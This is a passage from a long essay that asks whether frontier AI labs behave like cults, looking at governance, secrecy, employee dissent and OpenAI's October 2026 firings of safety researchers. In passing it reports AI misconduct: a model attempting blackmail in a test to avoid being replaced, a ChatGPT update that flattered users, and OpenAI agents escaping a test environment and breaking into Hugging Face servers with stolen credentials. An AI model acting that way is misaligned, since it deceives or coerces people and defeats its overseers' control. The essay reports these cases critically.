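Even employees with no particular feelings about Altman had good reasons to sign, so a signature rate above 90 percent doesn't by itself show devotion. The most important reason was money. Investors were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if Altman and much of the staff left. For many employees, it was the first chance to turn their shares into cash.

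Pressure from colleagues probably also mattered. As the list grew, a missing name became more conspicuous, and anyone who hesitated could expect to work under Altman again if the letter succeeded. One employee later told Business Insider that long-serving staff had called colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. This is a single anonymous account, but some lobbying almost certainly took place, because the campaign reached nearly everyone within days.

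Signing also carried little risk. Microsoft had promised the signatories jobs, so they weren't risking unemployment, and the board gave in before anyone had to carry out their threat to leave. Employees who simply wanted OpenAI to survive could also see that reinstating Altman was the quickest way to save it, especially since the directors wouldn't explain what he had done.

Each of these motives would lead many employees to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show why they signed. Information about how employees with few or no shares behaved, or what people privately told trusted colleagues, would help. Without it, the letter is good evidence that OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back but weak evidence that they revered him.

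Later testimony makes it seem less likely that Altman's closest colleagues revered him. In an October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo to the independent directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who also signed the letter asking for Altman's return. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also said he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way. Sutskever was a co-founder who had worked there for eight years, so his expectation may be evidence that the staff had no great personal devotion to Altman.

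Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a 2024 podcast interview that some employees were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against people. She spoke on the record as a former board member, but she also had a reputation to defend after the firing went badly wrong. If she is right, some employees signed out of fear, which would be more cult-like than signing out of enthusiasm.

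An independent review commissioned by OpenAI's new board found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to Altman's firing. This counts against Willison's reading of the crisis as a dispute over safety and commercialization. It also means that the central complaint was about Altman personally, and he still returned as CEO.

OpenAI gets a partial score for founder reverence. Its directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive and used it, but they couldn't prevent his return. This happened once, under an ownership structure that OpenAI has since changed.

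### Musk and Hassabis

Most reliable accounts of how employees regard Musk concern his other companies, such as Tesla and Twitter, so it is unknown whether xAI's engineers admire him, fear him or just like the work. xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Musk is chief executive and has long held a large majority of the votes. Since nobody there can overrule him, xAI gets a partial score based on its ownership alone.

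Demis Hassabis has a Nobel Prize and many admirers, but Google owns DeepMind and can replace him. It has also overruled him on something he cared about. In 2021 Olson, then at The Wall Street Journal, reported that Google had ended years of talks in which DeepMind's leaders asked for more independence. Nobody has published much about what happens to DeepMind employees who contradict him, so the lab scores "unknown".

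### Can employees change a leader's mind?

OpenAI's employees supported its executives in the 2023 letter, but they have recently gotten them to change course. Brockman, now the company's president, had planned to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticized. He dropped the plan in the fall of 2026.

Curi presents this as one of several cases in which researchers, whose scarce skills give them unusual bargaining power, have changed what executives do. Researchers and other employees say they also helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California.

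Employees who take credit for a decision may exaggerate their part in it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the pace of the company's technical progress drives its policy. Brockman may also have noticed that voters were turning against AI companies, which would make a large political donation less attractive whatever his colleagues thought. But a source close to the Trump administration, who had no wish to flatter the researchers, also described them as influential, complaining that they had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy.

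Only a small group of employees has this influence. The researchers whom executives listen to are among the best paid and most sought after in the industry, while a recruiter or an office manager at the same company may have no influence. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition for "pacing the frontier". This suggests that many employees feel free to sign petitions, though signing with a thousand others is safer than contradicting a founder alone.

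Even so, these events are hard to reconcile with a founder whom staff treat as the only source of important ideas. OpenAI's researchers disagreed publicly, and Brockman kept his $25 million.

### Who can remove a founder?

Persuasion fails if leaders won't listen, but Anthropic and OpenAI also have formal bodies that could remove their leaders. Both arrangements are unusual.

Anthropic divided its shares into five classes before its stock listing. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, lists who can vote on what.

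| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
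| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The founders' 50.1 percent comes from a single share, which they keep no matter how many of their other shares they give away. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow the split among public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The arrangement ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to the holding company for 90 days. Anthropic warns investors that, until then, they generally "will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

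Founder control of this kind is common and is weak evidence that founders are revered. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, which usually lets founders keep most of the votes.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is much less common. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose four of the seven directors, while the founders choose the other three through their shares. On paper, the trust's directors can outvote the others and replace Amodei. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, neither of whom depends on Amodei for his career.

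The check may be weaker in practice. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October one of the trust's four board seats was empty and the chief executive could break ties. The vacancy meant that if the three directors chosen by the trust had voted against the other three, who included both Amodeis, Dario Amodei could have cast the deciding vote. This may have changed since, because loops expected Anthropic to amend its rules again before the listing.

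Employees also have a formal role, although it may not restrain the founders. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees' special shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only if employees are willing to side with it, and employees devoted to the founders could help them remove the main check on their power. At OpenAI in 2023, staff support helped Sam Altman return as chief executive after the directors fired him.

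There is no public sign that Anthropic's trust or board has ever considered removing Amodei. That may be because he has done nothing to deserve it, or because they are afraid to. Anthropic is rated "weak" for founder reverence because the trust formally has the power to outvote the founders, and because employees have publicly endorsed Coxon, a harsh critic of the company, while still working there. The rating would rise to "partial" if the founders overrode the trust or if Coxon's supporters lost their jobs.

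OpenAI's formal checks are stronger than they were when Altman returned. In October 2025 the company reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public mission alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the corporation and, under an agreement with California's attorney general, can appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

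Many of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

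Normally, Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release. An internal group advises him, and the safety committee would have to step in to stop him. Aprill pointed out that companies don't have to disclose much about how they govern themselves, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the committee ever challenges Altman in private.

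## How closed are the labs to the outside world?

All four labs keep a great deal secret, but much of it is what any technology company hides from competitors. The amount of secrecy is therefore weak evidence of whether a lab is cult-like. What the lab hides, and from whom, matters more. Most of OpenAI's employees, for example, probably know no more than outsiders do about whether the safety committee ever challenges Altman.

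Secrecy counts toward the marker when a lab keeps its employees from outside information or conceals its own bad conduct, but not when it protects a training method from Google or a foreign intelligence service. The same confidentiality agreement that protects a new algorithm may also bar employees from revealing that the company skipped a safety test, and an employee who signed it may not know which facts she is free to discuss.

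### Protection from rivals and spies

The labs have good reason to worry about spies. On October 13, 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

Some former employees were not surprised. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the company who described complaints about lax security that predate ChatGPT's release in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept many research notes on Slack and GitHub. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its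 most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

These employees asked OpenAI to keep more secrets from its staff, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its leaders withhold information to control people. They took the complaint to top executives and the board, although some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

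SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report, describes how OpenAI closed off some of its most important projects through "tenting", a system in which only people admitted to a project can see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI used tenting for o1, a model it developed in 2024. It also installed fingerprint scanners at sensitive labs, vetted staff more closely and disconnected part of its infrastructure from outside networks. The company sped up these changes after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. One person told the Financial Times that at first "you either had everything or nothing", but that more people gradually got access to what they needed.

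Tenting can suppress dissent even if nobody intends it to. Employees outside the tent can't object to a project they've never heard of, and those inside can discuss their worries only with others working on it. But defense contractors separate their teams in a similar way. And employees whose work computers are cut off from the internet can still read the news at home.

### Amodei's "information hazards"

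Dario Amodei wanted tighter secrecy at OpenAI years before the company adopted it. In 2018, when OpenAI still prided itself on publishing freely, he began pushing for a review of papers for "information hazards", meaning facts that are dangerous if people know them. For example, a paper could alert a rival country to a major advance. 凤凰网 adds that he often wrote memos in his apartment on a computer not connected to any network, then gave colleagues printouts instead of sharing a Google document. He told one colleague he would not visit China because he feared being kidnapped.

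This may have looked paranoid in 2018, but his worry that foreign countries would try to steal OpenAI's research looks reasonable now. OpenAI was similarly cautious about GPT-2, an early language model. It announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the full version for about nine months, citing the risk of misuse. Some of Amodei's colleagues thought GPT-2 was too primitive and error-prone to justify much alarm.

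Amodei also shut out people inside the company. OpenAI's staff usually shared their work in Slack channels and a codebase that everyone could see. Two people with knowledge of the matter said that his safety team made many of its channels and repositories private, and that the team he later led to build GPT-3 did the same. This caused friction with colleagues outside his circle. Seven people who worked with him said he kept trying to gain more control over OpenAI's technology, so the secrecy may have been partly about control. He would have wanted both secrecy and control if he thought the technology was dangerous and didn't trust Altman with it.

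Hiding work from colleagues is closer to cult-like secrecy than locking a server is, because the colleagues can't judge the work for themselves. But Amodei was one of several managers at a company he left in 2020. How he treats information at Anthropic is more relevant, and he seems to tell employees there a lot.

Heath (2026) writes in *Dario's big leak* that Amodei often sends long memos to staff and that they almost never leak. As of March 2026, Heath could find only two that had. One was about courting investors in the Middle East, and the other, about the quarrel with the Pentagon, included harsh remarks about OpenAI. Outsiders may know so little about the memos because employees are loyal, fear for their jobs, or own shares that a leak could hurt. But Amodei shares his candid opinions about investors and the government with thousands of employees, so he is not hiding the company's most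 awkward decisions from them.

Vendrov calls today's Anthropic a massive organization with "many silos and secrets", which is true of most companies with 5,000 employees. The evidence of cult-like secrecy at Anthropic is weak. The score would rise if, for example, documents showed managers hiding failed safety tests from staff who needed to know.

### A year inside OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen gave one of the most useful accounts of how OpenAI handles information internally, because he had little obvious reason to attack or flatter the company. He had co-founded Segment, a data company that sold for $3.2 billion in 2020, so he probably didn't need the job. He worked at OpenAI as an engineer from May 2024 to June 2025 and published a long blog post about it three weeks after leaving. He wrote that there was no "personal drama" behind his departure and that he wanted a fresh start.

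*Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that French-Owen found OpenAI "a very secretive place". He was not allowed to tell anyone in detail what he was working on. According to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos*, the company divided its Slack into workspaces with different levels of access. French-Owen regularly read news stories about things OpenAI hadn't yet announced to its own staff.

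Employees who learn about their company from the press are badly informed by their managers, but they do get outside news. Lifton's milieu control would keep that news from them.

According to French-Owen, OpenAI's staff also paid close attention to X. If a tweet about the company went viral, someone there would probably read and consider it, and a friend of his joked that OpenAI "runs on twitter vibes". Many people on X dislike OpenAI, so its employees could hardly avoid hearing criticism. Hao's description of them as living in echo chambers could still be partly right, because many of the accounts AI researchers follow belong to other AI researchers.

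French-Owen also described a company where ideas did not come only from the top. When he asked about the plan for the next quarter, he was told there wasn't one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, were circulating before the company decided to launch one. Gizmodo suggests that OpenAI's secrecy is also meant to control its public image. That is plausible, but it is Gizmodo's interpretation, not something French-Owen reported. French-Owen also worked mainly on a product, so people on the most sensitive research may have had a different experience.

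The best evidence that OpenAI hid facts from people who needed them concerns its directors. In a 2024 podcast interview, Helen Toner said the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Toner had her own conduct to defend, but Sutskever's memo had also accused Altman of lying. Directors need accurate information even more than employees do, because their job is to judge the chief executive.

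A group of current and former AI lab employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter in June 2024 warning that the labs were hiding risks. They gave few specifics. The only concrete complaint that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, gave The New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that agreements they had signed may have prevented them from saying more. They may also have had nothing worse to report. The letter's lack of detail is poor evidence for either explanation, because an outsider would see the same letter in both cases.

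OpenAI gets a partial score for secrecy, based mainly on Toner's account of how one executive dealt with one board. The score excludes the agreements employees signed, because those belong under exit cost.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence, which is not one of the four labs, is probably more secretive than any of them. Sutskever co-founded it in 2024, after leaving OpenAI, to build a superintelligent AI that is safe. Investors have valued it at more than $30 billion, although in 2025 it had no product and its website had little beyond a 223-word mission statement.

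lennxa's *This Scientist Left OpenAI Last Year* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company, which then had about 20 employees, discouraged them from mentioning it on their LinkedIn profiles. Candidates who came for an interview had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, a container that blocks wireless signals. CTech found no sign on the door of the Tel Aviv office.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is more secretive than OpenAI or Anthropic, but secrecy alone doesn't make a company a cult, and SSI seems to keep its secrets from outsiders rather than from its own employees. Globes' *SSI Israel hires first senior researchers* cites an industry executive who knows the company and says that it has no team leaders and that everyone works on a common project, with little separation between Tel Aviv and Palo Alto. If so, SSI's employees may know more about their company's work than OpenAI's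 employees know about theirs. CTech reports that many SSI employees also work from home, which is unusual for a group that wants to isolate its members.

The LinkedIn rule is more worrying, because people who feel they shouldn't name their employer will find it harder to discuss their work with friends. But it was apparently a request rather than a ban, and deterring recruiters from richer companies is reason enough for it. The executive who described the company's structure may never have worked there. The company has very few employees and none has given a detailed account of it, so it is unknown whether the company hides things from them.

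### What the labs publish

Frontier AI labs publish far more about their work than most secretive organizations, but they have become less open about how they build their models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and amount of computing power out of the technical report, citing competition and safety.

DeepMind was once known for publishing freely, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its review of papers. Current and former researchers described a longer chain of approvals and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. A former researcher said the company was especially reluctant to publish results that helped competitors or made Gemini look bad in comparison with their models.

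Delaying a paper to keep a lead over OpenAI is ordinary commercial secrecy. Blocking one because it makes Gemini look bad would be more serious, since it would hide information customers and regulators might care about. Even then, the researchers who wrote the paper would know what was in it, and their colleagues could probably find out. DeepMind scores "weak" for secrecy because it reportedly hides things from the public and its rivals rather than from its staff.

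AI developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades developers on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, testing and users. xAI tied for last place in 2025 with 14. The researchers changed their criteria between the two editions, so some of the fall in the average may come from harder questions.

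*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 study by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that leading AI companies and universities had produced since 2020. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. Problems in use often embarrass a company, which could discourage it from publishing on them. But many of the labs' researchers came to work on alignment, so the trend may reflect their interests instead.

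A company's willingness to publish things that make it look bad is better evidence of openness than the number of its papers. Labs usually release a new model with a system card, a report on how it behaved in tests. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in the card for Claude Opus 4 that, in a test, the model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. The same month, OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI admitted that it had launched the update even though some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. Companies choose what to disclose and may be withholding worse things, but a group whose leaders must never be wrong would not have published OpenAI's explanation.

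Google and xAI were slower to publish model cards in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its card, and xAI published Grok 4's card the month after releasing the model. These delays made both companies less open with the public, but they are weak evidence of what their employees know. It is unknown whether xAI hides important facts from its staff.

The labs also let employees speak in public more freely than many large companies do. Curi describes "largely freewheeling policies" that allow researchers to boast about their work on X, insult rivals and give their views on the AI race. But OpenAI's firing of three employees in October 2026 over sensitive information suggested there are limits. The labs probably tolerate this openness in large part because researchers have bargaining power, so other staff may not have the same freedom.

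### Outside evaluators

Independent testers can check some of what the labs claim. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some before release. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but publicly criticized parts of Anthropic's reasoning.

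The company usually decides how much an evaluator sees. When METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave it unusually deep access, including the model's written reasoning and answers to questions about how the company had trained the model. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said that none of its other published reports had been subject to it. Readers couldn't know whether OpenAI had asked METR to remove anything from the report.

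Outside testing is some evidence against a closed culture, because it gives employees information about their company's products that doesn't come from their managers. The evidence is limited, however, because testers examine the models and learn almost nothing about whether employees can disagree with their managers.

### Long hours and free croissants

People who spend all their time with colleagues may stop hearing other views, even if nobody restricts what they read. This social enclosure would give a company a kind of control over its employees that a confidentiality agreement can't.

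French-Owen's description of the Codex launch is the most detailed account of working hours at any of the labs. A team of 17 built the product in seven weeks. He worked most weekends, and most nights he worked until 11 p.m. or midnight, woke to a newborn at 5:30 a.m. and was back in the office at 7. He called the pace incredible and was proud of the result.

At Anthropic, employees feel a similar urgency because they believe AI is advancing exponentially and that the moment won't last. A former employee quoted in 凤凰网 described the work as a civilization-scale opportunity that people had to seize. This belief could keep employees at work longer than a manager's order would, and it would also make them feel guilty about going home.

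These accounts are anecdotes, and people are more likely to write about an exhausting product launch than about a quiet month. None of the four labs publishes figures on its employees' hours, so there is no good way to compare their hours with those of junior bankers or hospital doctors, who also work through the night. Long hours would raise the score only if a lab used them to keep people away from their families and friends, and none of these accounts describes that.

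Comforts at work are even weaker evidence. Vendrov remembers fresh croissants at early Anthropic, which Arnott might have counted as a lure, but Google served employees free meals long before Anthropic existed. An employee who eats dinner at the office every night may lose touch with her friends, but she may also eat there because she dislikes cooking.

Work at an AI lab can also isolate employees from each other, which theories of cults don't anticipate. Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for two of Anthropic's products, said that her Claude Code team had found work becoming "a lonely experience" because everyone spent so much time with AI agents. The company responded with hackathons and lunches where people program in pairs (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*). The team needed these events because its members weren't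 talking to each other enough, which would be a strange problem in a socially enclosed group, though a suspicious reader could still see the events as company-organized friendship.

### Friends, spouses and housemates

The people who founded and funded the labs have unusually close personal ties to one another. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely tied to effective altruism, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI and disclosed its conflicts of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, lived with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, OpenAI researchers who also advised the foundation. He was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and married her that year. In 2018 she went to work at OpenAI, where she often smoothed relations between her brother and Greg Brockman, her former colleague at the payments company Stripe.

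Anthropic grew out of this circle. Several of its early backers were prominent in effective altruism, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who is now in prison. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

Someone in this circle who came to think Anthropic was making a terrible mistake could have found herself at odds with her employer, her housemates and her brother-in-law. That social pressure is real, but Anthropic didn't create it. The friendships, the shared house and the engagement all predated the company by years. Such overlaps are common in small professions in expensive cities like San Francisco, where people marry within their field and young researchers share houses because the rent is high.

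The circle also includes people at rival companies. Christiano now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was an early investor in Anthropic. A cult usually discourages friendships with its competitors. Anthropic's founders tried at least once to keep personal and professional ties apart, by rejecting the idea of giving Amodei's girlfriend a role.

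Effective altruism may make employees less dependent on the company for their views. The movement has its own forums, charities and conferences, where people who have never worked at a lab debate whether anyone should work at one. Nolan reports that prominent people in AI safety broke openly with Anthropic before its stock listing. Employees with old friends in those circles are therefore likely to hear harsh criticism of their employer from people they respect. The movement has its own orthodoxies, and someone who knew only effective altruists would have a narrow set of friends, but Anthropic doesn't control what those friends say.

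The present workforce also differs from the early circle. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) cites investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months. OpenAI grew so quickly that French-Owen was among the longest-serving 30 percent of its staff after a year. Most people at either company were therefore outsiders until quite recently. Some who joined Anthropic expecting an effective altruist organization were surprised to find many ambitious researchers rather than "armchair philosophers". Amodei doesn't consider himself part of the effective altruism movement, according to a person who has worked closely with him.

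New employees who move to San Francisco for the job may be more vulnerable than the founders' old friends, because their colleagues could be the only people they know there. Nobody has published evidence on how they spend their evenings. According to Slashdot, The Washington Post's reporters found a "tight-knit culture" at Anthropic, where employees call themselves "Ants". The nickname is weak evidence that the company is closed to outsiders, since Google's employees also call themselves Googlers.

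Anthropic and OpenAI both score "weak" for social enclosure. Their employees argue with strangers on X, and Vendrov discussed his doubts about Anthropic with a friend and with a critic of AI labs he had never met. xAI and DeepMind both score "unknown" because no such accounts exist for either. DeepMind's main office is in London, far from San Francisco's group houses.

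## What happens to employees who disagree?

Employees who hear criticism of their lab may still be afraid to repeat it at work. Whether the company punishes them for repeating it is the marker that best separates a cult from a strong culture, because employees' agreement is more likely to be sincere when critics keep their jobs and pay. Only penalties count toward the score, since managers everywhere reject criticism.

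This marker is also unusually hard to judge because employers almost never admit to firing someone for disagreeing, and critics sometimes break rules that anyone would be fired for breaking.

### Speaking out in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the leading labs were "gaming with our lives" by racing to build ever more powerful models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), the labs he meant included OpenAI, where he had worked before. Several Anthropic employees then publicly endorsed his concerns.

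The evidence that Anthropic punishes dissent is weak. Anthropic could no longer fire Coxon, so his colleagues' behavior is better evidence of how free its employees feel. They had jobs and valuable shares to lose, but they sided with him just after he accused Anthropic of recklessness. Reporters were following the story closely that autumn, so a firing would probably have made headlines, but a worse performance rating or a dull new assignment would not have. Vendrov and Zarkesh also don't describe any penalty for their doubts.

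Some OpenAI employees were just as blunt that month. On September 10, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher, posted on X that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote, "I’m quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang, who also worked on safety there, responded to Coxon's resignation by warning that speeding toward AI that improves itself was dangerous.

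Lab employees who estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction are defying their employers less than it may seem. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of things ending very badly at 25 percent, so an Anthropic employee who said 10 percent could sound more optimistic than he does. Many people at the labs joined because they thought AI was dangerous, and a leader who wants the public to take the technology seriously may not mind employees repeating that view. Korbak took more of a risk because he criticized OpenAI itself.

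More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed the "pacing the frontier" petition. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter published in October by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. That is about one in twenty of the 8,000 people the company planned to employ by the end of the year.

Employees had been more cautious two years earlier. The June 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" warned of hidden risks and called for better whistleblower protection, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. By September 2026, Balesni and Korbak evidently thought they could criticize the company or its industry under their own names and keep their jobs.

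About three weeks later, OpenAI fired them both, along with Wang.

### The October firings

The Wall Street Journal first reported this on October 1, 2026. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that three people "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", which broke its rules and the trust its work depends on. The company did not name them or describe the information.

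Two of the three, Korbak and Balesni, had been working on a very sensitive investigation. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company. Wang, the third, was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

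The three gave separate accounts of what had happened to them.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. The head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the open letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while he worked on it, and he made every effort to follow the rules in place at the time.

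Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to make a joint safety commitment, which would have been hard to do without talking to people outside OpenAI. In the letter, he and his colleagues write that he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three of them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

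Wang said the company's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access so she could help with recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she told them she no longer needed it. The executive's messages appeared mixed in with her own. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

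OpenAI rejected their version on October 9. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust. It also told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, including violations of its rules on handling information, but gave no specifics.

OpenAI's position on METR is unclear. The Straits Times carried an AFP report that the alleged violations included work with an outside organization that evaluates AI models. A week later, OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it explained them to Forlini. Korbak insists that METR was the only reason he was given. The reporters may have summarized OpenAI's position differently, or the company may have had several grounds and mentioned only some of them each time.

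### A chilling effect?

The three addressed their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to give outside auditors ongoing access, as it had promised, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to publish clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. They also asked OpenAI to share the letter with staff.

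Their main complaint was about how the firings affected the people still at the company. Before the firings, they wrote, employees could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and OpenAI encouraged them to consult independent experts. They said their former colleagues were now afraid, and that nobody there can know what is allowed if "conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal." Wang went further on X, writing that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

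People who have just lost their jobs are not neutral judges of their former colleagues' mood. No current employee has confirmed the effect under their own name, but frightened employees wouldn't do so. Outsiders could still look for signs of it by counting how many OpenAI employees criticized the company under their own names before and after October, or by asking METR whether its contacts had become slower to answer.

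Even if OpenAI fired all three for good reasons, the firings could have frightened other employees. Employees who know that a colleague lost his job for sending a secret file to a competitor can avoid doing that, but if they know only that the company stopped trusting three people who worked with outsiders, they may avoid outsiders. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not discussing individuals, but it could still publish the rules.

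Complaints of this kind are older than the firings. In Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish. This is hard to reconcile with the open culture that the three remember. But they were mostly talking about arguments and contacts, not publication, and they may have seen a better period than he did.

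### What the two sides agree on

On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Sam Altman a letter about the case with 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared and with whom. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

The letter also brought up a detail that looks bad for both sides. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before firing them and found they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

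Many people in AI set their messages to disappear out of habit, and labs that worry about spies have reason to approve, though a person who does this may be hiding something from an employer. If the messages are gone, the researchers also can't use them to clear themselves. Companies do examine phones when they look for a leak, but the phone check is still troubling. An employee who thinks her employer may read her private chats will be careful about whom she talks to, and that comes closer to control of outside information than anything else in the record of these labs. It matters a lot whether the three could have refused without losing their jobs.

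OpenAI fired three safety employees who had publicly expressed concerns about AI. Two of them dealt with outside safety experts as part of their work, and the third opened a message meant for an executive. OpenAI has not published its evidence against them, and all three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI fired these employees for their criticism. Safety employees who work with outside groups are more likely than most to criticize their company. They are also more likely to break its rules on information, because they handle sensitive material and regularly talk to outsiders. Even if OpenAI enforced those rules fairly, critics would still be among the people it fired. The October firings included at most three of the 394 OpenAI employees who signed the petition.

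It is odd, though, that OpenAI fired three people at the same time for what seem to be three different reasons. One investigation may have uncovered several violations. On September 1, The Information had published an article about a confidential technique behind one of OpenAI's models, and a company looking for the source would read a lot of messages and emails. The three deny being the source and point out that the article undermined their own work. Alternatively, OpenAI may have decided to get rid of three people it found difficult and then looked for reasons.

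Some of the evidence that would decide between these explanations probably still exists:

- The rules in force in September, and any instructions OpenAI gave Korbak about METR. If he broke a written rule he had received, OpenAI's account becomes much stronger.
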